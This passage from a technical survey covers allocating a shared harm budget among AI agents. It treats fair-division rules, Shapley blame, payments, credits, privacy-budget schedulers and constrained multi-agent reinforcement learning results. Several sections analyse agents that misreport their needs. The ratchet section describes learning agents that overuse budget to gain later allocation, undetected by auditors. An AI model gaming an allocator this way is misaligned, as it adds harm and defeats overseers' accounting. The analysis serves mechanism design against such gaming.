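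This is fairer to agents that have waited, but it also hurts newcomers. The fourth agent has the same present claim as agent 1, but it gets 1.11 units while agent 1 gets 2.21, because the fourth agent has no past shortfall. Starting from equal awards or the Talmud rule avoids most of this problem. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that their adjustment then preserves the guarantee of 1/n.

Other fairness properties fail when past shortfalls count. Under the ordinary proportional rule, no agent gains when another arrives. In a counterexample by Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, two agents share 15 units when a third arrives with a small present claim and a large past shortfall. The agent with the smaller award rises from 1.18 units to 2, while the other drops from 13.82 to 12. Because of the shortfall, the method assigns the third agent far more budget than it can now use, then splits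 the excess equally between the other two, up to their claims.

### Dividing the blame for joint harm

An allocator might instead reduce the future share of agents that caused harm. It must then work out how much harm each one caused, which is difficult when their actions interact. Suppose agent A alone would cause 2 units of harm and agent B alone 3, but together they cause 9. An agent's Shapley value, which Friedenberg and Halpern used to divide a group's blame, is the harm it adds, averaged over every order in which the agents could be added. If A comes first, it adds 2 and B adds 7. If B comes first, it adds 3 and A adds 6. A's average share of the harm is therefore 4, and B's is 5.

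For n agents, let h(S) be the harm that a group S would cause without the others. Agent i's share is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ h(S ∪ {i}) − h(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the size of the group. The random arrival rule averages over orders in the same way, with budget in place of harm.

The Shapley value is the only method that meets four conditions. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, lists them as follows.

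- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: an agent's share for two incidents together is the sum of its shares for each.

A simpler method divides the 9 units in proportion to the harm each agent would have caused alone, which gives A 3.6 and B 5.4. This method fails for data leaks in which two answers are harmful only in combination, because each answer alone causes no harm, which leaves no proportions to use. The Shapley value still assigns half of the harm to each answer.

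The opposite problem arises when either agent alone would have caused the harm. Lawyers discuss the case of two people who separately light fires that merge and destroy a house. The usual legal tests of causation ask whether an act was necessary for the damage. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that under these tests neither person would be responsible, because neither fire was necessary. The Shapley value makes each responsible for half.

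*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies the Shapley value to teams of language-model agents and argues that an agent gains almost no credit by duplicating another's work. The two fires suggest otherwise, because an exact copy takes half the credit from the agent it copied. The copy gets full credit when it is counted before the original and none when it is counted after, and the Shapley value averages the two.

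Splitting the harm from interaction equally may also seem unfair when one agent was reckless and the other careful. In the example, 4 of the 9 units arise only because A and B act together, and the Shapley value assigns 2 to each agent. If A is judged three times as much at fault as B, a weighted version can assign 3 of these units to A and 1 to B, for totals of 5 and 4. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, another 2016 article, Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches American legal guidance, which recommends apportioning damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

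The result also depends on what the other agents are assumed to do. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have given the westbound car an 80% chance of stopping and the northbound car a 40% chance. To measure the harm from a group of cars, Mu and Najib assume that every car outside the group does its best to avoid a crash. The chance of a crash is 12% even if both cars brake, so Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 88 percentage points. They assign 64 to the westbound car and 24 to the northbound car, because the westbound car was better able to prevent the crash.

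If the comparison were instead with a junction without the other car, neither car could have crashed alone, so each would bear half. Mu and Najib's comparison is reasonable for judging how the cars behaved on the day, but it could discourage investment in safety. If the westbound car's brakes were as poor as the other's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, even though the unavoidable risk would rise from 12% to 36%. An allocator would have to treat the choice of brakes as part of the car's conduct to avoid rewarding poor brakes.

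Shapley shares are useful for a harm budget because they add up to the actual harm. If the allocator charged A and B only for the harm each would do alone, 4 units would go uncounted. But the allocator can't use the shares to decide whether to let B act after A has acted. B would then add 7 units, so the allocator must check that at least 7 are left, even if it later charges B only 5.

Exact calculation is impractical for large fleets because there are too many groups. Twenty agents form about a million groups, and thirty form more than a billion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the use of the Shapley value to explain predictions, describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 inputs. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) covers games in which a group's value is the product of its members' individual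 numbers, such as the probability that several independent agents all avoid failure. Exact calculation is much easier for these games because the work grows only with the square of the number of agents.

In other cases, an allocator can average over a random sample of orders. The estimate is right on average, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its typical error. In the example with A and B, the typical error is 0.2 units with 100 orders and 0.02 with 10,000.

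Sampling still requires knowing what would have happened if only some of the agents had acted. After a real incident, investigators observe only the harm from the whole group and have to estimate what smaller groups would have caused. If they thought that A alone would have caused 4 units instead of 2, its share would rise from 4 to 5. The method is much better suited to a fleet that the allocator can rerun in simulation than to one whose agents have already acted on real customers.

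## Mathematical results on agents that misstate their needs

The most useful split depends on how productive each agent is, and an agent can gain a lot by lying about its productivity. In the three-agent example, the allocator divides the 14 units in proportion to a², so the agents get 1, 4 and 9. Suppose agent 1 claims that its a is 3 when it is 1.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
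| Allocation, all honest | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Value produced | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Allocation after the lie | 5.73 | 2.55 | 5.73 | 14 |
| Value produced | 2.39 | 3.19 | 7.18 | 12.76 |

The lie more than doubles the value that agent 1 produces for its principal. It also cuts the total value to 12.76, which is below the 12.96 that the equal split produces without needing any reports from the agents. Total harm is still 14 units, so an auditor who checked only the ceiling would not detect the lie.

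An agent always gains more by overstating its a further. Agent 1, for example, would get 12.4 units by claiming an a of 10. If the allocator rejects claims above 10, every agent does best to claim exactly 10, so the rule produces the same equal split it was supposed to improve on.

### Claims and the uniform rule

An allocator can ask for less information, such as the number of units each agent's tasks need, but agents can exploit this just as easily under the proportional rule. With claims of 6, 12 and 24, the agents get 2, 4 and 8 units. If agent 1 doubles its claim to 12, it gets 3.5. If all three double their claims, the awards are again 2, 4 and 8, but an agent that stays honest while the others exaggerate gets less than if all were honest.

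Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, studied retailers that order from a supplier with too little stock. Under proportional allocation, there may be no equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that leaves every retailer content with its own order given the others. In those cases, a retailer can justify an excess order of any size.

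Under equal awards, agent 1 gets 4.67 units whether it claims 6 or 12. This rule is one half of the uniform rule, which Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, showed to be the only good answer to a particular version of the problem. In that version, each agent has a most-preferred amount and is worse off the further its award lies from that amount in either direction. If x_i is the preferred amount that agent i reports, the uniform rule awards

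min(x_i, c) when the reports add up to more than the budget,

max(x_i, f) when they add up to less,

where the allocator sets the common cap c or the common floor f so that the awards use up the budget exactly. A harm budget can go partly unused, so only the first line matters here.

If the agents want 2, 12 and 24 units, the cap is 6 and they receive 2, 6 and 6. Agent 1 gets what it wants. Agent 2 can't raise the cap by claiming more, and it would get less if it claimed less than 6. The rule is strategy-proof, meaning no agent gains by misstating its needs, whatever the others report.

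Sprumont proved that no other rule is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous. Here, efficient means that in a shortage no agent gets more than it wants, and anonymous means that awards depend on the reports and not on who made them. All three conditions are necessary. The equal split is strategy-proof and anonymous, but it would give 4.67 units to agent 1, which wants only 2. The proportional rule is efficient and anonymous but rewards false claims. Serving agents in a fixed queue is efficient and strategy-proof but favours the agents at the front.

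The proof starts with a single agent. If a rule is efficient and strategy-proof, the other agents' reports must determine a range of amounts, and the agent must receive the amount in that range closest to the one it prefers. Otherwise the agent could do better by misreporting its preference. If the rule is also anonymous, the range must depend on the others' reports in the same way for every agent. Since the awards must add up to the budget, only one rule meets all these conditions.

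The agents in the running example have no preferred amount, because a·√b keeps rising with b. All three would claim the full 14 units, and the uniform rule would give them the equal split. With a fixed penalty of 0.4 of value per unit, the agents prefer 1.56, 6.25 and 14.06 units, and the uniform rule awards 1.56, 6.22 and 6.22. They then produce 13.72 in total, 2% below the best possible, and none of them can gain by lying as long as it counts the penalty against the value it produces.

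The remaining 2% is lost because the rule caps agents 2 and 3 at the same amount, although agent 3 makes better use of it. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. For the retailers' problem, *Capacity Choice and Allocation* proves that no rule that induces honest orders also maximises the retailers' total profit.

### Payments

The market method of Ono and Williams finds the best split by announcing a price, but its agents never pay anything, so agent 1 can exaggerate its demand as easily as its productivity. If agents paid the market price, large ones would have a motive to understate their demand. When agent 3 is honest, it buys 9 units of the budget at 0.5 each and gets a value of 9, so it keeps 4.5 after paying. If it acted as though its a were 2, the price would fall to 0.40, and it would buy 6.22 units and keep 4.99.

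Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, named after three economists, remove both motives. The allocator chooses the split that maximises total value according to the reports. Each agent then pays the value that its presence costs the others:

payment_i = (most the others could produce without agent i) − (what the others produce with agent i present).

Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 could produce 13.49 with the 14 units. With agent 1 present and honest, they produce 13, so agent 1 pays 0.49.

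| Report | Allocation | True value | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, honest | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Agent 1, claiming a = 3 | 5.73 | 2.39 | 3.12 | −0.73 |
| Agent 3, honest | 9 | 9 | 3.37 | 5.63 |
| Agent 3, claiming a = 2 | 6.22 | 7.48 | 2.13 | 5.35 |

After payment, an agent's payoff is its own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount its report can't affect. The allocator chooses the division that maximises total reported value, so an agent that reports its own value truthfully gets the division that maximises its payoff. This holds even if the other agents lie.

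The protection against misreporting covers each agent separately. A principal that owns agents 1 and 2 can gain slightly by understating agent 2's productivity, because agent 1 then gets more units and pays less for each. The payments in the example total 5.69, and refunding them based on what each agent reported would give agents a new reason to lie.

Payments encourage accurate reports only if whoever decides what to report cares about the money. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its principal pays. Payments therefore work if the principal decides what the agent reports, or has instructed the agent to weigh costs as the principal would, but not if the agent makes its own reports and pursues only its task.

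During training, a deduction from an agent's reward can take the place of a payment. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats changes to an agent's reward function as payments from an outside party that tries to raise the agents' total welfare while intervening as little as possible. After training, a deduction changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent has learned or been instructed to take account of it.

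### Artificial currencies

Credits that can be spent only on harm budget avoid part of this difficulty. An agent that cares only about its tasks still has a reason not to waste credits, because it will need them for later tasks.

*Online Resource Sharing* (2025) analyses a scheme for dividing one item per round over T rounds. Agent i starts with α_i · T credits, where α_i is its fair share. In each round the highest bidder gets the item and pays its bid in credits. Credits have no value in themselves, so each agent tries to get as much value as it can from the rounds it wins.

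Suppose an allocator has one large block of harm budget to assign each week, and two agents want it.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to agent A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Value to agent B | 2 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

If the allocator asks each week which agent needs the block more, both can always say that they do. Tossing a coin produces a total of 19 on average. Suppose instead that each agent has 4 credits and bids 2 in each of its two best weeks. A wins weeks 1 and 3, B wins weeks 2 and 4, and the total is 30, the maximum possible. If A instead spends 1 credit in week 1 and 3 to outbid B in week 2, it has none left for week 3 and gets 10 instead of 17.

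But the agents still don't bid according to their true needs. If A guesses that B will stay out of weeks 1 and 3, it can win both for a tenth of a credit each and spend 2.1 credits to win week 2 as well. A gains only 1 from this, and B loses 7.

One remedy is to reuse payment rules that already reward honesty. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for doing this. Each round uses an ordinary mechanism designed for money, but the agents pay in credits. Once an agent's balance is too low to cover the largest payment it might owe, the mechanism counts all its later reports as zero.

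Credits can work better when agents care more about the future. If γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to this one, the best mechanisms fall short of the ideal allocation by an amount proportional to 1 − γ. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) gives a mechanism that achieves this rate for any number of agents. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 should therefore cut the shortfall roughly tenfold. An agent that shuts down after one task has no future rounds, so it will spend all its credits. Its principal should hold the credits instead, which also prevents the principal from getting more by starting another copy.

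A fixed supply of credits suits a fixed number of rounds. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) explains that when allocation goes on indefinitely, many designs keep the number of credits in circulation constant, either by having agents pay each other or by redistributing each round's payments. Some researchers call such a currency karma. Earlier schemes could require a planner to estimate how much money each user would have spent. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) argues that efficient behaviour can emerge without such a planner because users have to think about their own future needs.

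Credits can also work in a single round if there are several things to buy. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), each buyer spreads its credits over several items and can't save, exchange or transfer them. Putting more on one item means putting less on another, so an agent that exaggerated its need for the data-exposure budget would get less of the server-load budget.

### The ratchet

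If an agent's next allocation depends on how much it uses now, the agent has a reason to use more than it needs. US car makers create this incentive when they give scarce models to the dealers with the highest past sales, a system called turn-and-earn. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, modelled this system with two retailers and two periods, a quiet one followed by one that may be busy.

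Their allocation formula can also be applied to a harm budget. Suppose two agents share a ceiling of 14 units a week. In a quiet week, each gets value 8q − q² from q units, which is highest at q = 4. In the following busy week, each gets 20q − q², which is highest at q = 10, so together they want 20 units. With fixed shares, each gets 7. Under the ratchet, each gets 7 plus half the difference in quiet-week use (its own minus the other's).

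| | Quiet-week use | Quiet-week value | Busy-week allocation | Busy-week value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent, fixed shares | 4 | 16 | 7 | 91 | 107 |
| Agent that overuses alone | 5.2 | 14.56 | 7.6 | 94.24 | 108.80 |
| Its rival | 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 87.04 | 103.04 |
| Each agent, both overuse | 5.5 | 13.75 | 7 | 91 | 104.75 |

An agent gains 1.8 if it alone overuses its allocation. If both do, neither gets more in the busy week, and both are worse off than under fixed shares. Harm in the quiet week rises from 8 units to 11.

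Cachon and Lariviere prove the same pattern for retailers, who sell more than suits them and gain no advantage over each other. The supplier benefits because it sells stock that would have sat idle. With a harm budget, nobody benefits, because the extra use is only extra harm. The incentive disappears if the ceiling is so high that it never binds, or so low that it already binds in quiet weeks. Lariviere and Lu (2012), in *Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon*, find that the outcome can be unequal over many periods, with one retailer becoming the sales leader and staying ahead until demand falls very low.

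A learning agent can learn the ratchet without knowing the allocation rule or intending to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that is followed by more total reward. Suppose an agent tries different amounts in quiet weeks while its rival stays at 4, and its training counts the reward from both weeks. Using 4 units earns 107 and using 5.2 earns 108.8, so training moves it towards 5.2. If the two agents then adapt in turn, the amounts go from 5.2 to 5.44 to 5.49 and settle at 5.5. Neither agent has made a false statement, so an auditor searching their messages for deception would find none.

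The effect is stronger when later reward counts for more. If training multiplies the busy-week reward by γ, each agent's quiet-week use settles at 4 + 1.5γ, so it stays at 4 when γ is 0. A designer could therefore prevent the ratchet by ending each training episode before the next allocation, but the agent would then also fail to learn useful foresight, such as saving credits. Overuse might still emerge if an operator keeps the versions of an agent with the best record over several weeks, because those will tend to be the ones that happened to overuse.

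These figures are calculated for one example. No published simulation appears to show learning agents acquiring this behaviour when the harm budget is allocated by past use. The retailers in Cachon and Lariviere's model work out their best strategy in advance, so the result establishes the incentive but not how quickly or reliably a trained agent would find that strategy.

An allocator can remove an agent's incentive to overstate its needs by using fixed shares, or reverse that incentive by counting past use against the agent. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) studies a rule that favours users who have received less so far, and proves that overstating demand never benefits a user. Understating it sometimes does, because a user that takes less now gets priority later, but the user's total is always less than double what it would get by reporting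 truthfully.

In the British ratchet in radiation protection, an agent shows that it can manage with less, and the allocator then breaks its promise and cuts the agent's share, although no formula requires the cut. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that this problem is less severe when there are many agents. If the allocator exploits one agent's honesty, the others stop revealing what they need, which gives the allocator a reason to keep its word. For example, an allocator that cut agent 1's share after a frugal month might save 3 units but get no truthful information from agents 2 and 3 afterwards.

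### Privacy budgets shared by rival users

Differential privacy is the most developed case of a cumulative harm budget that rival users share. It adds random noise to a calculation so that including or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the calculation's privacy loss. This factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and 2.7 when ε = 1. Two calculations with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, so an organisation can cap the total and deduct each calculation's loss from it.

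These charges remain valid even for answers that are harmful only in combination. Someone who knows the exact average salary of a whole company, and the exact average without one employee, can work out that employee's salary. If both answers contain noise, the sum of their charges limits what the answers reveal together. Most other harms from combined leaks have no charge that limits them in this way.

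*Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that divides a shared privacy budget among jobs that train models on a company's user data. Unlike processor time, privacy budget never comes back once a job has used it. The company splits its data into blocks, for example one per day, each with its own budget. Each job states how much it needs from each block, and a scheduler called DPF uses these requests to divide the budget.

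1. Each new job unlocks a fair share, 1/N of the budget, in every block it requests, until the whole budget is unlocked.
2. The scheduler ranks the waiting jobs by the largest fraction of any one block's budget that they request, with the smallest first.
3. It goes down the list and grants each job its full request if the unlocked budget covers it, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose there are two blocks with a fair share of 1 in each. The first job requests 0.5 and 1.5, and has to wait because only 1 is unlocked in the second block. A second job arrives and requests 1 and 1. It gets its full request first because its largest request is smaller than the first job's. A third job then arrives and requests 1.5 and 1. Its arrival unlocks enough for the first job to run, but the third job has to wait.

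Luo and colleagues prove four properties. A job among the first N to request its blocks gets its budget immediately if its demand is no more than the fair share. No job gains by misstating its demand. No waiting job would be better off with the budget of a job granted while both were present, unless the two rank equally. No further job can run on the unlocked budget without taking budget from another job.

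Misstating a job's demand doesn't help, because asking for too much moves the job down the list with no benefit, and asking for too little leaves it unable to run. This proof assumes that a job is worth nothing below its stated demand and gains nothing above it. Luo and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that programmers tune a model for a particular budget, but they also note that programmers may want more budget to make their models more accurate. If accuracy rises smoothly with budget, a programmer who needs only 0.3 has an incentive to ask for the full fair share of 1, which the scheduler will grant at once.

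The system also relies on programmers to add the promised noise and use no more budget than they were granted. It doesn't guard against fake jobs, which could take up places among the first N. A version that unlocks budget over time, instead of as each job arrives, keeps the other three properties but loses the guarantee of an immediate fair share, because a stream of small jobs can keep a larger one waiting indefinitely.

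In a test where three quarters of the jobs each needed 1% of a block's budget and the rest each needed 10%, serving jobs in order of arrival granted 28 jobs. Dividing the budget evenly among the waiting jobs granted at most 38. DPF granted up to 100, but only by granting no large jobs.

Even DPF can waste budget, because it ranks jobs only by their largest request. If one job requests budget from three blocks and three others each request slightly more from just one of those blocks, DPF may run the first job and leave no room for the rest. *DPack* (Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues, 2022) ranks jobs by their requests across all blocks, and would run the other three instead. On a workload modelled on an Alibaba computing cluster, DPack ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as DPF. But it ran only 60% of the jobs that requested no more than their fair share, while DPF ran 90%. DPack can also give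 important jobs more weight, but if users chose those weights themselves, they would have the same motive to exaggerate as agent 1.

Separate allocations can also waste budget when two analysts ask the same question. Each uses budget on a fresh answer, although showing the second analyst the first answer would cause no further privacy loss. *Residual Privacy Budgeting with Weighted Scarcity Allocation for Online Query Answering* (2026) saves budget by reusing earlier answers, and describes combining this with fairness among analysts as an open direction. Firms that divide a privacy budget today may use a much simpler method. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) gives an equal split across experiments as its example of a manager's rule of thumb.

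Users can also pool their answers, so *DProvDB* (2023) sets a limit for each analyst and another for all of them combined. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that individual limits can fail even when nobody colludes. Suppose several analysts each run a first query and follow up only if the result is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so a newcomer learns something about that value just from being refused. In the paper's model, the excess leak grows in proportion to the number of analysts. A single limit on everyone's combined use doesn't have this flaw.

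But a single limit is open to sabotage. Big Bird manages the privacy budgets in a proposed web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. Each browser holds a budget for its user, and any website can draw on it. If the shared budget is 8 and each site may use 1, an attacker with eight domain names can exhaust the budget in one visit by redirecting the user through all of them, after which honest sites get empty reports.

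Big Bird limits the damage an attacker can do by tying budget to user actions, which the attacker can't easily fake. It caps how much budget each site can use, both where advertisements appear and where purchases happen, and lets each deliberate user action, such as a click, bring in only two or three new sites. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the damage then grows with the number of real user actions the attacker can attract, however many domain names it owns. On real advertising data without an attack, suitably sized caps left the typical error at 5.2%, the same as without caps, while caps that were too tight raised it to 14%. The draft web standard has adopted the method.

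The proof doesn't cover honest sites that do business with the attacker, and an attacker with many domains, users and clicks can still do serious damage. Even so, the same approach would suit AI agents better than an allowance per agent. An allocator could release harm budget for each genuine customer request, so a principal with ten customers would get no more budget by running a thousand copies of an agent than by running one.

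## Experiments with agents trained or planned under a shared budget

Researchers have recently used constrained reinforcement learning, the branch of safe reinforcement learning that caps expected cost, to divide a shared budget among simulated buildings, robots, cars and warehouse agents. A related planner divides a risk budget among robots as it chooses their routes.

The usual method adjusts a common penalty per unit of cost, λ, after each batch of experience. If C is the agents' total cost and d the budget, the update is

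λ ← max(0, λ + β · (C − d)),

where β sets how fast the penalty moves. With a budget of 10, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.3, a cost of 14 raises λ to 0.5, and a cost of 8 in the next batch lowers it to 0.4. Starting with a high λ makes agents less likely to overdraw during training, but Kushwaha and colleagues note that it can also slow their learning.

Applying the same λ to every agent divides the budget among them, even though it looks neutral and nobody chooses the shares. In the example of three agents with 14 units, a common penalty of 0.5 per unit leads to a split of 1, 4 and 9 units, which has the highest total value.

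If the training program instead assigned half of the responsibility for the harm to agent 1 and a quarter to each of the other two, λ would readjust until the harm was again 14 units, but the total value would fall from 14 to 13.88. Unequal penalties can still help in more complicated cases, such as when one agent's behaviour affects another's reward, when some agents' rewards should count for more, or when the agents haven't finished learning.

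### MACPO: separate limits for each agent

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO, an early algorithm for several agents that share one reward. Each agent has its own costs and its own limit on each cost. To apply MACPO to the 14 units, a designer would have to split them into three limits before training, such as 4.67 each, and the algorithm would never move budget from one agent to another.

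MACPO updates one agent at a time, in random order. Each update makes a small change that should raise the team's reward, given the changes already made to other agents, while keeping the agent's own expected cost within its limit. The algorithm also leaves a margin for the other agents' changes, because one agent's action can raise another's costs later. For example, a car that runs a red light may cause a traffic jam that endangers people elsewhere.

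Gu and colleagues prove that if the algorithm calculates everything exactly, no update lowers the team's reward or breaks a limit. With neural networks it has to approximate, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The researchers also built a simpler version, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which replaces the hard limits with penalties. In tests on simulated robots with different agents controlling different joints, both methods reduced measured harm to about zero, even when they started from unsafe behaviour. Neither earned more reward than the best method without limits. The results come from five training runs with different random seeds.

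Both methods still serve as baselines, but a low cost can mean the agents have learned very little. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), both had near-zero costs after a million steps because their robots had barely learned to move. The paper's own method, which uses a multiplier, exceeded its cost limit of 25 on one robot between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, then fell back below it.

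### LiRA: learning each agent's share of the penalty

Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), the method that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the common λ and learns the responsibility shares. With N agents and several shared limits, each limit has its own λ and its own set of shares, so agent i trains on

reward_i − N · Σ_k λ_k · ρ_ik · c_k,

where c_k is the group's cost of kind k, λ_k is the penalty on it, and ρ_ik is agent i's share of that penalty. A designer can set a small minimum share so that no agent escapes the penalty entirely.

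Cao and colleagues prove that changing the shares can change the agents' total reward while the total cost stays at the budget. The theorem is about equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour within the shared limit. It assumes that each agent has diminishing returns, costs are convex and the same limits stay binding. A further condition ensures that each set of shares leads to only one equilibrium. A small change in the shares then moves the equilibrium smoothly, and λ adjusts to keep the cost at the budget. Some nearby set of shares improves total reward unless it is flat in every direction.

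A simplified version of one of the paper's examples has two agents that each want 3 units but may use only 4 between them. An agent that falls x units short loses x²/2. With equal shares, λ settles at 1 and each agent falls 1 unit short, for a total loss of 1. With shares of 3/4 and 1/4, the agents face penalties of 1.5 and 0.5 per unit and fall short by 1.5 and 0.5 units. They still use 4 units, but the total loss rises to 1.25. Equal shares are best here, but if the first agent's loss counted three times as much as the second's, the best shares would be 1/4 and 3/4. The weighted loss would then be 1.5, compared with 2 under equal shares.

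Unequal shares can also help when agents affect each other. In another of the paper's examples, two agents share two limited resources. Agent 2's use of the first resource benefits agent 1, while agent 1's use of it hurts agent 2. These effects are reversed for the second resource. The best plan gives agent 1 three quarters of the responsibility for the first limit and one quarter for the second. This raises the total reward from −0.5 to −0.375 without changing either cost. If each agent's share had to be the same for both limits, equal shares would be best.

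During training, the agents may be far from any equilibrium, so LiRA estimates the effect of the shares by looking ahead. Each cycle has five steps.

1. Save the current state of training and make several copies of it.
2. Train each copy for a few updates under the current shares, with fresh experience for each update.
3. Measure the total reward that the agents in each copy earn, leaving out the penalties.
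4. Estimate how that total would change if each share were slightly larger or smaller, and adjust the shares.
5. Discard the copies, return to the saved state and train the real agents under the new shares.

The estimate in step 4 has two parts. If φ stands for the numbers that determine the shares and W for the total reward after the lookahead, the rate at which expected reward changes with φ is

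E[ dW/dφ ] + E[ W · Σ_t s_t ],

where s_t measures how a change in φ would alter the probability of the experience collected for update t. The first part covers what the agents learn from given experience. The second covers the fact that agents trained under different shares behave differently and so collect different experience. A lookahead needs at least two updates to capture the second part, because the agents collect the first batch before the shares can affect them.

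### Results on four tasks

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate λ for each agent. In CityLearn, the task with three buildings, the cost is the electricity the district draws above its cap. In MABIM, 400 agents each manage one product's stock, with limits on rejected orders on two routes between warehouses and stores. In Harvest, seven agents gather a common resource under one shared cost. MetaDrive has four cars and a limit on safety events. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, or six for MetaDrive.

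| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate λ | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn: reward (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn: excess electricity (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM: reward (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM: rejections, route 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
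| MABIM: rejections, route 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: reward | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive: reward | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive: events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

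LiRA has the highest average reward in all four tasks. Its gain over equal shares ranges from 1% in MABIM to 29% in MetaDrive. But there are few runs, and their results vary widely. If the runs are independent, each gain is only 1.0 to 1.3 times its standard error, so any one of them could easily be due to chance. Four gains in the same direction are better evidence than one, and these standard errors may be too large because the methods used matching seeds.

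In CityLearn, the separate-λ method gives the same result as equal shares. Each building's λ starts at the same value and responds to the same district cost, so the three values stay equal. Separate penalties don't divide a shared cost unless something distinguishes the agents.

A method can also stay within budget on average while some of its runs exceed it. In CityLearn, LiRA's average is just under the budget of 28.76 kWh, but the standard deviation over three runs is 7.48 kWh, so at least one run must have been more than 4 kWh over. With equal shares, at least one run must have been about 3 kWh over. In MetaDrive, LiRA's average was 11% below the limit on safety events, but at least one of its six runs must have exceeded the limit. An owner who needs every deployed fleet to stay within budget would have to test each trained fleet separately or aim for a lower average.

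In MABIM, no method kept the first kind of rejection within its budget. LiRA exceeded it by 4.7% and equal shares by 5.7%. In Harvest, every method used only about half of the budget. The update rule lowers λ whenever a method is under budget, so the penalty should have been small by the end of training. That makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from dividing the penalty well.

### What changed in the buildings

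Cao and colleagues examined one pair of matched CityLearn runs in detail. Under equal shares, two buildings were often too cold and the third was often too warm. LiRA gave the two cold buildings larger shares of the penalty.

| Building | Main problem under equal shares | Learned share | Change in electricity (kWh) | Change in comfort reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too cold in 314 of 719 steps | 0.395 | −37.6 | +4,430 |
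| 2 | Too cold in 232 steps | 0.387 | −32.7 | +480 |
| 3 | Too warm in 318 steps | 0.218 | −18.9 | −30 |

The two cold buildings used less cooling, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable. The district's excess electricity fell from 25.4 to 23.8 kWh. Nearly all the gain in comfort came from building 1.

This is a real improvement, but the larger penalty seems to have corrected a mistake that training had not yet removed. Building 1 would have been better off with less cooling even without a limit on electricity, and a fully trained program would have learned this from its own comfort reward. The improvement therefore wasn't mainly a matter of deciding which building should make a sacrifice. Each building's reward depends on its own comfort, so equal shares might well be best once the programs had finished learning, as in the simple example with two agents.

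The real agents in CityLearn trained for only 3,600 steps (30 cycles of 10 batches, with 12 steps per batch), about five times the length of the final test. In each cycle, LiRA also ran eight lookaheads, each with two training batches and one test batch, so it used 24 extra batches for every 10 that trained the real agents. A stricter comparison would give the equal-share agents the same total simulation, to test whether they stopped overcooling on their own.

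The result also depends heavily on LiRA's settings. In CityLearn, the main configuration uses two updates per lookahead, eight lookaheads and a step size of 0.05 for the shares. Cao and colleagues varied these one at a time.

| Setting | Reward (thousands) | Excess electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | −14.51 | 28.73 |
| 3 updates per lookahead | −18.13 | 29.34 |
| 4 updates per lookahead | −19.03 | 31.52 |
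| 4 lookaheads | −16.02 | 28.91 |
| 12 lookaheads | −16.68 | 29.12 |
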